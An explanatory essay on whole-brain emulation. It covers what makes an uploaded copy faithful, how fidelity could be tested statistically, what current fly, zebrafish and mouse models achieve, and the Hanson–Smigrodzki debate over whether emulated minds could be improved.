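# Improving uploaded minds, and what that means for the fidelity of whole-brain emulation

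## What is whole-brain emulation, and what makes a copy faithful?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which should then behave as the brain did. Nobody has done this for a human. Researchers in the field still use definitions from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

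An emulation is a running copy of a brain, and the original is the person whose brain was scanned. An upload is an emulation thought of as that person, though the term leaves open whether the person has survived. The maker is whoever builds, pays for or runs the emulation, other than the upload itself.

Whole-brain emulation usually aims for fidelity, meaning that the emulation closely matches the original in brain activity, abilities, memories, character and behaviour. But someone with a failing memory may not want the failure copied, and an employer may want an emulated worker who never gets bored. Whether such improvements make a copy less faithful depends on what a faithful copy has to match.

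### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in three parts. While the animal is alive, researchers record its neurons with electrodes or fluorescent indicators, and stimulate some cells to see how others respond. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It contains little about the molecules that set how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a cell fires.

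In the last step, modellers give each neuron an equation. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up incoming pulses, slowly loses charge and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models simulate the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers tune the unknown values until the network reproduces the recordings, then connect it to a simulated body and surroundings.

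Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating a brain doesn't require knowing how it produces thought, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which they change. This depends on what they call scale separation: there must be a level of detail at which summarizing the smaller processes works as well as simulating them, just as one can emulate a computer's logic without tracking its electric currents. If the brain has no such level, they accept that emulation is infeasible. Participants in an informal poll at their 2007 workshop placed the level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of the cell's metabolism. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

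### Imitating behaviour and reproducing mechanism

A program can act like a person without working like one. Sandberg and Bostrom call the first achievement simulation and reserve "emulation" for the second, and they give the difference a mathematical form. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by the rule

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

where I is the input, and let it produce the output O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F = f as well, give or take a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

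An emulation can't be required to behave exactly as the original brain would. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until the original and the copy did different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets it does something the original might have done.

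Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

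In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington took a fixed network based on the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and trained an artificial network to translate between it and a simulated fruit fly's body. The simulated fly walked, even though a worm's wiring does not emulate a fly's brain, so a convincing walk is poor evidence of how a model works inside. The reviewers at the journal *eLife* mostly accepted this warning, but one group wanted the experiment repeated with shuffled or random wiring, and another reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have contributed to the walking.

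### The roadmap's success criteria

The table below lists the possible achievements in the order Sandberg and Bostrom rank them. They did not ask which of these achievements an improved copy could reach, so the last column applies their wording to that case.

| Level | What it demands | Could an improved copy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list, complete scan, brain database (1a, 1b, 2) | An inventory of components, a full 3D scan, and a database that combines them | Does not apply, since nothing runs yet |
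| Functional brain emulation (3) | A good range of the species' basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking | Yes |
| Species-generic emulation (4) | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn | Yes, unless the edit removes a normal capacity |
| Individual emulation (5) | Activity characteristic of one brain, with most of its memories and skills | Yes, if the edit is modest |
| Social role-fit emulation (6a) | Acceptance in a role, such as a job; at the limit, acquaintances cannot tell copy from original | The job, yes; the acquaintances, only if the change does not show |
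| Mind emulation (6b) | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have produced | Only in part, if the edit alters feeling |
| Personal identity emulation (6c) | Being a continuation of the original person | Disputed |

The individual level is a looser standard than it sounds. The emulation must resemble the original brain more closely than any other brain does, and other people's brains are much less similar, so a copy with a quicker memory would easily qualify. On a strict reading, it would no longer qualify once somebody ran an unedited copy too, because that copy would be closer to the original. Sandberg and Bostrom also refer to a "fully functioning" brain at this level, but they do not explain what to compare the emulation with when the original is ill.

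An improved copy can pass one test of role-fit and fail another. An employer who wants the work done will be glad of a copy that does it better. The stricter test is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell the two apart, and a copy can fail it by being noticeably better than the original.

Mind emulation is defined in two ways, and an improved copy might meet only one of them. The first definition requires the same kind of experience that this particular brain would have had, and a copy designed to wake without the original's dread lacks some of that experience. The second requires only that the emulation be conscious in the way a normal human being is, which the same copy might achieve. Whether the copy would continue the original's life is a question for theories of personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom leave the top three levels largely unexamined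 and admit that it is not obvious how they relate to one another.

### Five ways to depart from the original

Joan is a hypothetical 60-year-old with mild memory loss. She forgets names and tells the same story twice in an evening. She has also been anxious for most of her adult life. She has agreed to a scan, and her upload could come to differ from her in five ways.

An unintended change to an upload could start with a scanning error, such as a tracing program losing a thin fibre between two sections or mistaking a cell that inhibits its neighbours for one that excites them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) has the second kind of error in its model of a fruit fly. A neuron called APL inhibits the fly's memory cells in life but excites them in the model, because the software that predicts each neuron's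 transmitter got APL's wrong. A similar error could make Joan's upload forget a holiday in Wales or make the anxiety worse, and perhaps nobody would notice.

Modellers can deliberately simplify an emulation without deciding to change Joan. Suppose they leave out stress hormones to save computing time. If her anxiety depends partly on those hormones, the upload may be calmer than she ever was, and her family may mistake the omission for a cure. The upload would also lack whatever else the hormones did for her.

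An edit made before the upload first runs concerns Joan. The upload's maker might strengthen the circuits that store new memories or damp those behind her worrying. Restoring her memory to what it was at 45 would be a repair, meaning a change that removes damage. Making it better than it ever was would be an improvement. Joan can agree to either change beforehand, but her upload can't because it doesn't exist yet.

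Some edits bring a copy closer to its original. When Minnick and colleagues simulated their fly's wiring exactly as scanned, an odour activated 68 per cent of the memory cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies. They reduced the output of one class of synapse to 0.15 of its original value, and the figure fell to about 7 per cent. Joan's maker would surely need to make many corrections like this. But the target came from measurements on other flies. If Joan's maker tunes her model until it looks like a healthy human brain, they may remove her memory loss as if it were a fault in the scan, along with some of what is peculiar to her. In practice, it could be hard to tell whether a change corrects an error in the copy or repairs the person.

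Self-modification comes later and requires an upload that wants something. After running for a month, Joan's upload might decide to reduce its anxiety, much as the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes how an emulation might change an emotion by "twisting a knob". The maker could have made the same change to the model at the start, but here the upload chooses it after having lived as the copy.

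Finally, Joan's upload will learn. It will meet people, change its mind about a neighbour and pick up some Portuguese. The biological Joan would have changed too, and the roadmap's species-generic level requires a full capacity for learning, so an upload that stayed exactly as scanned would be a less faithful copy. To judge fidelity a year later, we should compare the upload with what Joan might have become in that year, rather than with the scan. In the notation above, learning changes the state x but not the rule f, whereas an edit can change either.

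Running faster, keeping backups and having a new body belong in a separate group, because they change Joan's situation without editing the brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for a difference in speed when they define a successful emulation. A backup is a stored state and does nothing until someone runs it. A new body can have larger effects. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, kept two simulated fly nervous systems fixed and swapped the muscles of the simulated body for motors and other engineered devices. A reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of 40 set-ups. When an added controller did the stepping, walking speed fell by more than half with some of the devices. A new body can therefore change how an upload behaves without any edit to the brain model. It may also change the mind through learning, if an upload whose heart cannot race gradually finds less to worry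 about. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, would not accept the separation between changing the body and editing the mind. "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts," she said in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* If she is right, a new body is a departure from the original, just as an edit to the brain model is.

### What exists in late 2026

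No published work has produced a faithful emulation of any animal's whole brain. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, but attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed, as Davy Deng of MIT told the McGovern Institute. Work on the fruit fly offers the most evidence. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the fly's wiring to model more than 125,000 neurons as integrate-and-fire units. They predicted which cells drive feeding, then confirmed predictions in live flies. Minnick and colleagues added the nerve cord, bringing the total to 172,433 neurons, and reported in an October 2026 preprint that their simulated fly reached 95 per cent of odour sources, compared with 18 per cent when the connections were rewired. A month later Muñoz Arias, also in a preprint, rebuilt that set-up and traced the navigation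 to a hand-written rule that took a single number from the network. Muñoz Arias's own models extend the proboscis to sugar and produce leg reflexes, but they cannot walk on six legs or fly stably without engineered help. Researchers at the Janelia campus in the United States have presented a model at a conference that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, according to 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a Chinese newspaper report. In mice and humans, the largest pieces of brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list as mapped at the level of synapses measure about a cubic millimetre.

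Company claims go well beyond this. In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a start-up, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a far more modest result. The team connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body, chose by hand how a few neurons would steer it, and largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The body already had controllers for walking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script of the "if dust, groom" sort would have produced much the same video. The non-profit Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a model without the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual is generic and does not deserve the word "upload". That seems right, and by the roadmap's criteria it puts the individual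 level out of reach for now, even in flies. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that simulating a fly brain alone will take three to eight years, and a human brain probably a few decades.

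## How closely could a copy match, and how would anyone measure it?

Suppose scanning a human brain becomes practical and Joan's maker is ready to build her upload. The maker has to decide how much detail to pay for, and somebody has to check the result against Joan. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) treats these tasks as one problem. Linssen and Koene both belong to the Carboncopies Foundation and take it as an axiom that whole-brain emulation will succeed. In their account, fidelity depends on a long series of choices about scanning, modelling and computing. Most choices that bring the copy closer to the original also cost more, so the maker has to compromise, and tests should show which compromises do the least harm.

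### What a cheaper copy loses

Some losses begin with the scan. Manual proofreading suggested that a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain had missed some synapses. Tracing software finds more synapses if it runs for longer, but with diminishing gains. Even if such errors are rare, they may add up. If synapses hold our memories, as Linssen and Koene assume, missing synapses could distort or erase those memories. The upload would then seem to have retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Joan's maker could easily blame such a fault on her illness.

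Simplifying the neurons causes a different kind of loss. A detailed model divides each cell into thousands of compartments, short segments with their own voltages, and merging them reduces the computation needed. As more are merged, the cell's responses gradually diverge from those of the full version, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. The right number of compartments also depends on the test used, since a simplified cell may respond accurately to simple input but not to complex input.

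The level of detail needed for the chemistry inside cells is even harder to estimate. A common variant of the gene COMT, which affects how the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine, is associated with better working memory. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence-test scores, each with a tiny effect. A model that leaves out many processes because each looks negligible on its own could therefore lose something important.

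Running the model adds errors of its own. A digital computer has to simulate the brain in short time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons that should fire slightly apart fire together. Shorter steps reduce this false synchrony, but halving their length typically doubles the computing. Greater numerical precision also takes more computing. Computers normally use 64 bits to store a value, but some models use eight or fewer. Eight bits allow only 256 different strengths for a synapse, so an experience that should strengthen it by less than the gap between two levels may not change it at all.

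Nobody knows in advance whether spending more on bits or on compartments would bring the upload closer to Joan, and small errors may interact. Two competent makers with the same scan and budget could produce noticeably different uploads of her.

### Testing the network and the person

Linssen and Koene propose testing the network's activity as well as cognition and behaviour. For the network, testers would compare how often cells fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which cells tend to fire together and how the whole system responds to a stimulus. They need many measures because there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many variables. A mismatch may still be hard to interpret, since researchers generally cannot tell what a pattern of spikes means. For Joan, testers would also lack most of the figures needed for comparison. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method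 has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once.

The cognitive and behavioural tests mostly come from psychology clinics. In an N-back task, Joan would watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matched the letter N steps earlier. Other tests cover planning, language, dexterity and social understanding. Testers could also ask about events that only Joan would remember, which is probably the most direct check for missing synapses.

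All these tests measure how well the copy matches the original. If Joan scores 85 on a memory test, a copy that scores 105 is as far from her as one that scores 65. Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia too, though whether a maker ought to copy a disorder is a separate question. A copy that gains 20 points in memory and loses 20 in language has the same average as Joan but matches her on neither, so testers should add up the sizes of the differences and ignore their direction.

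They do not always distinguish how closely a copy matches the original from how well it performs. They describe more detailed models as performing better, which makes sense as long as modelling errors always make people worse. They also allow testers to measure fidelity against "stereotyped brains" instead of the individual. By that standard, a copy of Joan with a normal memory could count as more faithful than a copy with Joan's actual memory. Whoever makes the copy should have to say which comparison they are using before anyone sees the results.

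Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion". Researchers have no standard set of tests and do not know which ones overlap or what score is good enough. Which tests people accept will also depend on which sources of information they trust. Becoming an upload might change someone's needs and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately afterwards, before those changes confuse the comparison.

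A model can also pass a test because its builders tuned it to that test. In September 2026 a video circulated showing a simulated fly brain playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault reported in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that, according to the demo's creator, it was overtrained on a single track and did not generalize to others. The demo made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing. A fair test of Joan's upload would have to include situations that its maker had not prepared for.

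### How much can a test score show?

People do not get the same score every time they take a test. Psychologists describe this with a test's reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. The standard error of one person's score is

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

For a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. Comparing two sittings involves two such errors, so the standard error of the difference is 4.7 × √2, or about 6.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unchanged person's two scores will differ by no more than about 13 points 95 per cent of the time.

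Suppose Joan scores 85 on a memory test before her scan and her upload scores 93. Joan could easily have scored 93 herself on another day, so the result wouldn't support a claim by the upload's maker that it has a better memory. A score of 77 would be equally poor evidence of damage. If each takes the test only once, nobody can tell a small improvement or loss from noise.

Repeated testing narrows the range in proportion to the square root of the number of sittings:

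| Sittings by Joan and by her upload | Range for the difference between their averages if nothing has changed (95% of cases) |
|---|---|
| 1 each | ±13.1 points |
| 4 each | ±6.6 |
| 9 each | ±4.4 |
| 16 each | ±3.3 |
| 25 each | ±2.6 |

Testers would need about 15 sittings each from Joan and her upload to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of five points. If the scan destroys Joan's brain, she cannot sit the test again, so testers would have only her earlier scores for comparison. With four sittings from her, the range would stay above 4.6 points even if her upload took the test a thousand times. A well-checked copy would therefore require a good deal of testing before the scan.

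Averaging removes chance errors but not others. Joan will improve with practice, while her memory may decline over the months of testing. The maker can restore the upload to its saved state before each sitting so that it doesn't gain from practice. But it may then give exactly the same answers to the same questions, so testers would have to vary the questions or the simulated noise. Linssen and Koene also suggest rerunning the tests with a different time step or numerical precision to see how much the scores change.

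A large battery of tests creates false alarms. If Joan, unchanged, took 20 unrelated tests twice, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one difference fell outside its 95 per cent range. A small battery will pass a bad copy if its tests are too noisy to find a difference. It would be better to set a tolerance in advance and require the whole margin of error to fit inside it. If Joan and the upload each took a test 25 times, with a tolerance of five points, the upload's average would have to be within about 2.4 points of Joan's.

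### Does randomness rule out an exact copy?

Brains are also noisy, in that neurons respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that this may prevent a complete emulation. He cites findings that neural noise is "pink", or 1/f, with slow fluctuations stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and a single unusual event can have effects long afterwards. If Joan's brain works like this, she and a perfect copy could soon become very different. Shores suggests that trying to copy a specific brain might produce a different person.

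Under the roadmap's standard, a copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom would supply the randomness with a program that generates numbers with no obvious pattern. Shores doubts that such a program could imitate wild randomness. I think Shores conflates two separate issues.

A 1/f pattern describes the relative strength of slow and fast fluctuations. It does not by itself make extreme events common, and programmers routinely generate noise with this pattern. There is also a limit to how much a neuron's firing can vary, because the cell needs time to recover after each spike.

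Shores also defends analogue hardware, arguing that many quantities in the brain vary continuously while digital values have gaps between them. The roadmap applies the same standard here, requiring only that the gaps be smaller than the noise. Shores answers that the noise is useful, and cites work from 1991 in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn. That is a good reason to include noise in the model, but a digital computer can do this too if it uses enough precision.

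His own example is the best reply to the worry about identity. He asks whether a faithful copy of a slot machine should repeat the original's results or produce unpredictable results of its own. A casino would surely need the copy to have the same odds. By that standard, Joan's upload should be as likely as she was to lose its temper or forget a name, but it doesn't have to do exactly what she did on a given day. The objection still makes testing harder, because comparing odds takes many observations, and a short set of tests will miss rare events that might matter a great deal in someone's life.

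### Is the wiring enough?

Even a perfect map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome, might leave out part of the mind. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out that a connectome does not include serotonin, dopamine, hormones or the small proteins that neurons use as signals. These substances can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change people's moods by altering this chemistry rather than by targeting the connections.

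The fly model described earlier provides some support. Shiu and colleagues found that the model predicted no role in feeding for a cell type called Usnea, although experiments on living flies showed a strong one. They suspected that Usnea used a signalling protein that the model left out. When they disrupted a gene needed to process such proteins in those cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

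Supporters of emulation can reply that few of them want to copy the wiring alone. Zanichelli and colleagues include molecular labels among the usual ingredients. A model might represent a hormone by its concentration in each region, without tracking every molecule. Mandelbaum, who anticipates part of this reply, calls the view that the mind depends on processes below the level of the neuron "subneural functionalism" and warns that it makes emulation much less practical. If the necessary detail goes down to individual molecules, the project may be impossible. The reply therefore works only if a fairly coarse summary of the chemistry is good enough, which nobody has shown for a human brain.

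Mandelbaum's other objection is that conscious experience may depend on the particular machinery of living brains. He calls this the biological theory, and it is associated with the philosopher Ned Block. Block draws on experiments in which people briefly see 12 letters. When asked for all the letters, they can name only three or four. But when the experimenter picks a row after the letters have disappeared, they can name three or four from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that they experienced all 12 and that experience goes beyond what the mind can use or report. If he is right, theories that define consciousness by its function are wrong. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

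If it is true, he argues, uploads might lack desires, since desire seems to involve feeling, and without motivation they would do nothing. This last step is doubtful. If an emulation reproduces the activity that led Joan to make tea, its simulated body will make tea whether or not the emulation feels thirsty. Only the experience would be missing, and the proposed tests of activity and behaviour could not detect its absence. This is probably the most serious limitation of a full battery of tests.

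### How well do current models predict brain activity?

Shiu and colleagues give the clearest figures for the fruit fly. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended the largest segment of its proboscis. Their model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those predictions were correct. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, and 91 of those were correct. The total of 101 correct predictions out of 106 is probably the source of the "95 percent accuracy" in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

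The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the types produced movement, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases. The model did find 10 of those 14, which is a better sign. The wiring clearly mattered as well. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered the feeding neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths. But the team warns that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and firing rates are among the first things that Linssen and Koene would check.

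Researchers can record activity from almost the whole brain of a living larval zebrafish. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons for two hours while a fish responded to moving patterns and other images. They then asked various models to predict the next half-minute of activity, and compared the predictions with each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same image. When the models saw only the preceding few seconds, 53 of 120 runs beat that average at the end of the half-minute. Models that saw several minutes did better.

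Errors were larger in the pallium, which is a particular concern for a copy because that region probably contributes to learning and memory. Models that treated each neuron separately did about as well as some that combined information across neurons, so good predictions here do not show that a model has captured how the cells interact. Nobody knows how much better a perfect model would do, because some of the brain's activity is random.

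*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 when predicting each neuron's probability of firing one step (about a third of a second) ahead. This figure isn't directly comparable with the half-minute forecasts. Also, if most neurons are silent most of the time, a model that always predicted silence would have a small average error too.

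For mice, the best figures cover only the visual parts of the brain. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on recordings from eight mice watching videos, then adapted it to new animals. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted for noise so that the best possible score is 1. On scans from one mouse, its median score was between 0.58 and 0.76, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained on a single scan. Squaring the network's scores suggests that it captured roughly a third to three-fifths of the predictable variation. It also predicted responses to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as drifting stripes and moving dots.

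This network imitates the activity without copying the wiring, so in the roadmap's terms it is a simulation. Its success also came partly from what it had learned about other mice. Similarly, using data from other people's brains could improve the average score of Joan's upload while making it less like her in the ways she is unusual.

Measurement itself can easily create a mismatch. The follow-up study *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) compared the part of the screen each neuron responded to in the model and in the living mouse. The model's locations were closer to the centre. The researchers could not tell whether the model was biased or the traditional measurement was too simple, but when they applied the traditional measurement to both, the results agreed closely. Testers comparing Joan with her upload should use the same procedure on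 each.

A model could predict brain activity accurately without working as the brain does. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) studies this problem using a simulated zebrafish whose rules the researchers already know. They score each model on its predictions, including those for a type of stimulus left out of training, and separately on how well it recovers the true connections and responses to small disturbances. They propose that success on the unfamiliar stimulus is a strong sign that a model has learned the right mechanism. Nobody knows the true rules of a living brain, so testers would have to rely on signs like this one and on disturbing the brain and the model in the same way to see whether they respond alike.

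## Could an emulated brain be improved?

Suppose Joan's upload passes its tests and its maker wants to give it a better memory than Joan ever had. Whether this would work depends on the emulation's malleability, meaning how easily someone can deliberately change it without breaking it. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, expects that for a long time only limited adjustments will succeed. Others think an emulated brain would be so easy to alter that hardly anyone would keep running an unaltered one. Nobody has an emulated human brain to experiment on, so both sides argue from software, evolution and what we know about living brains.

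### From a rested copy to a new design

Some improvements require almost no understanding of the brain. A maker could save Joan's upload when it is rested and alert, and start from that saved state for each task. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because fatigue, boredom and distraction make people's performance vary so much. For longer jobs, the maker would save a new state after the upload had learned what the work required. Reusing saved states lets the upload work consistently at Joan's best level, but doesn't raise that level.

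A drug-like change adjusts one setting across the whole model, such as how strongly cells respond to dopamine. The maker has to know roughly how the setting affects people, but not how the circuits use it. The model also has to include the setting, so a maker who left out dopamine to save computing time cannot adjust the upload's response to it.

A maker could also alter many copies at random, test them and keep the best. This requires a good test and some idea of which settings to vary. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon admits that the brain looks "a whole lot like spaghetti code", meaning a program too tangled to follow. But she points out that evolution improved brains by trying variations. Engineers could do the same, then copy a successful version at once.

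Attaching a new module, such as a calculator or a searchable diary, takes more knowledge. Joan can already keep a diary, so a module that only showed text to the upload would add little. To supply a neighbour's name just as the upload is trying to recall it, the module would have to detect that attempt in the brain's activity and put the name somewhere the brain could use it.

Redesigning the whole brain would require understanding how its parts work together. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the examples of merging two copies of a mind and splitting off part of one. Hanson thinks the era of uploads would end once people could do such things, and declines to predict much beyond that point.

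### The case for easy changes

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* makes the fullest case that uploaded minds would be easy to modify. Its main contributor argues that an engineer could add a connection to Joan's upload by adding an entry to a table, whereas a surgeon adding tissue to her brain would have to restore its blood supply, get the mix of supporting cells right and thread new fibres through those that already connect distant regions.

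The engineer could also make any neuron fire at any moment and set the relative timing of a whole group. They could change how much transmitter a cell releases or how many receptors it has, including in patterns that genes never produce. Receptors affect what people enjoy, so changing them could change what the upload finds pleasant. The contributor expects engineers to run from tens of thousands to billions of cheap experiments and to learn quickly how the brain's structure produces its abilities.

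Copies also make better experiments possible. People in a drug trial differ from one another, and the same person may have slept badly or learned something between sessions. Joan's maker could run one saved state twice, with and without a change, and attribute any difference beyond simulated noise to the change. Hanson described this method in 1994, imagining people combining crude drug-like changes with reruns from identical starting points. He worried about what this might do to uploads' values and did not recommend it.

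All this would give engineers far more control than any surgeon has. But they would still have to find out what to set each receptor to, and even billions of experiments would cover a negligible share of the possible combinations. The case for improvement therefore depends on early experiments revealing patterns that guide the later ones. They probably would for simple functions such as reflexes, but this is much less certain for Joan's memory or judgement, which also take longer to test.

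### Porting code that nobody understands

Hanson argues that emulated brains would not be easy to improve. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that there are two ways to get an old program's function onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged. The second method requires no understanding of the program, and Hanson thinks brain emulation would work this way. If so, a maker could produce an excellent copy of Joan and still have no idea how to improve her.

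Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) concludes that emulations can't be usefully reorganized "beyond a limited set of tweaks". This rules out redesigning a mind but leaves plenty of room for small improvements, since the book also considers a labour market in which 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* gives a reason why brains should be hard to redesign. Programmers who need a new function usually start a new file and limit its connections to the rest of the code, so that later changes stay local. Evolution could not add brain tissue as freely, because tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. A new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact arrangement of what was already there. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this produced a brain that is well integrated but less modular than software, with dense connections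 everywhere. If the circuits that store names also help a person find their way home, strengthening them to improve memory for names could disrupt navigation.

He also thinks that software "rots", becoming more fragile and harder to change as programmers adapt it to new conditions, until they give up and rewrite it. Lemire (2015) objects that Hanson gives no mechanism for this, and points to Linux, an operating system whose core had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 contributors and was still growing. Hanson defended the idea again on a podcast, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

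Linux is a poor comparison with a brain because its programmers can read the source code and ask each other about it, and Joan's maker could do neither. But rot may not matter much here. Hanson himself sees little sign of it in the older brain systems that evolution built, only in what people learn over a lifetime. His argument about the tangle is stronger than his argument about rot.

### The Smigrodzki–Hanson exchange

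Hanson debated these questions in 2016 with Rafal Smigrodzki on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. Smigrodzki had spent several years looking for genes that wire part of the brain. In March, Hanson argued that even 100 megabytes of code could take a very long time to understand if it were tangled and people had only the object code, which machines run but people can hardly read.

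Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, replied that this describes only some of the brain. He accepted that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and hardwired. But he thought the cortex is highly modular and probably runs one fairly uniform learning procedure, so most of its complexity comes from experience. He compared it with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose learning method would be far shorter to describe than what the program had become after millions of games.

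Hanson answered that even if the difficult parts are small, people may take a long time to build substitutes for them. Smigrodzki agreed with the premises but not the conclusion, because he thought those parts mostly manage the gut and other bodily functions and contribute little to intelligence. He added that changing a gene in a mouse and measuring the effect takes six months to two years, whereas a programmer may see the first results of a change in five minutes. He estimated the advantage at about four orders of magnitude in time and cost. He also guessed that the genetic step from chimpanzee to human intelligence might amount to only nine kilobytes.

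Five minutes is a reasonable estimate for checking whether a program runs. But if Joan's maker wants to know whether an edit will make her upload quarrel with its friends over the next six months, someone has to simulate those six months. Faster computers would shorten the wait, though the upload would still experience the full six months.

In June, Hanson asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of financial programs from decades ago, again with only the object code. He thought extracting a generic mind from human brains would be very hard, just as it would be to extract a general-purpose financial system from those programs. He also asked whether Smigrodzki believed in software rot, given how little success people have reorganizing old systems.

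Smigrodzki thought the comparison failed because programmers wrote those systems in many languages and in great detail, whereas human brains differ only slightly from one another and organize themselves from a small number of principles. Whole sciences also exist to describe brains. He cited devices that use a few hundred electrodes to move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord, as evidence that engineers could separate the brain's functions. He argued that with access to every cell, they could protect someone's most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft".

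In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson replied that statistical software also learns from data, and that old examples of it would be just as hard to generalize from. He added that Smigrodzki did not know whether brains are more modular than most software, or whether a few principles would work without masses of other detail. He accepted the electrodes as one piece of evidence, but said the rest sounded like "wishful thinking".

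Hanson is right about the electrodes, which show that a device can pick up a signal about movement and take over from there. But they don't show that Joan's anxiety has its own module, or that learning to bypass a part of the brain would let anyone improve it.

Smigrodzki's argument about learning is better, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* develops a similar view, in which people are born with little more than machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and some simple circuits. But even if the learning method is simple, what Joan has learned with it may be complex. Someone who knew exactly how AlphaGo learns still couldn't tell which of its millions of numbers to change to stop it favouring a particular opening. In the notation used earlier, Smigrodzki's argument offers some hope of improving the rule f, but Joan's memories belong to the state x. A better rule might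 help her upload learn Portuguese faster without restoring any of the names she has lost.

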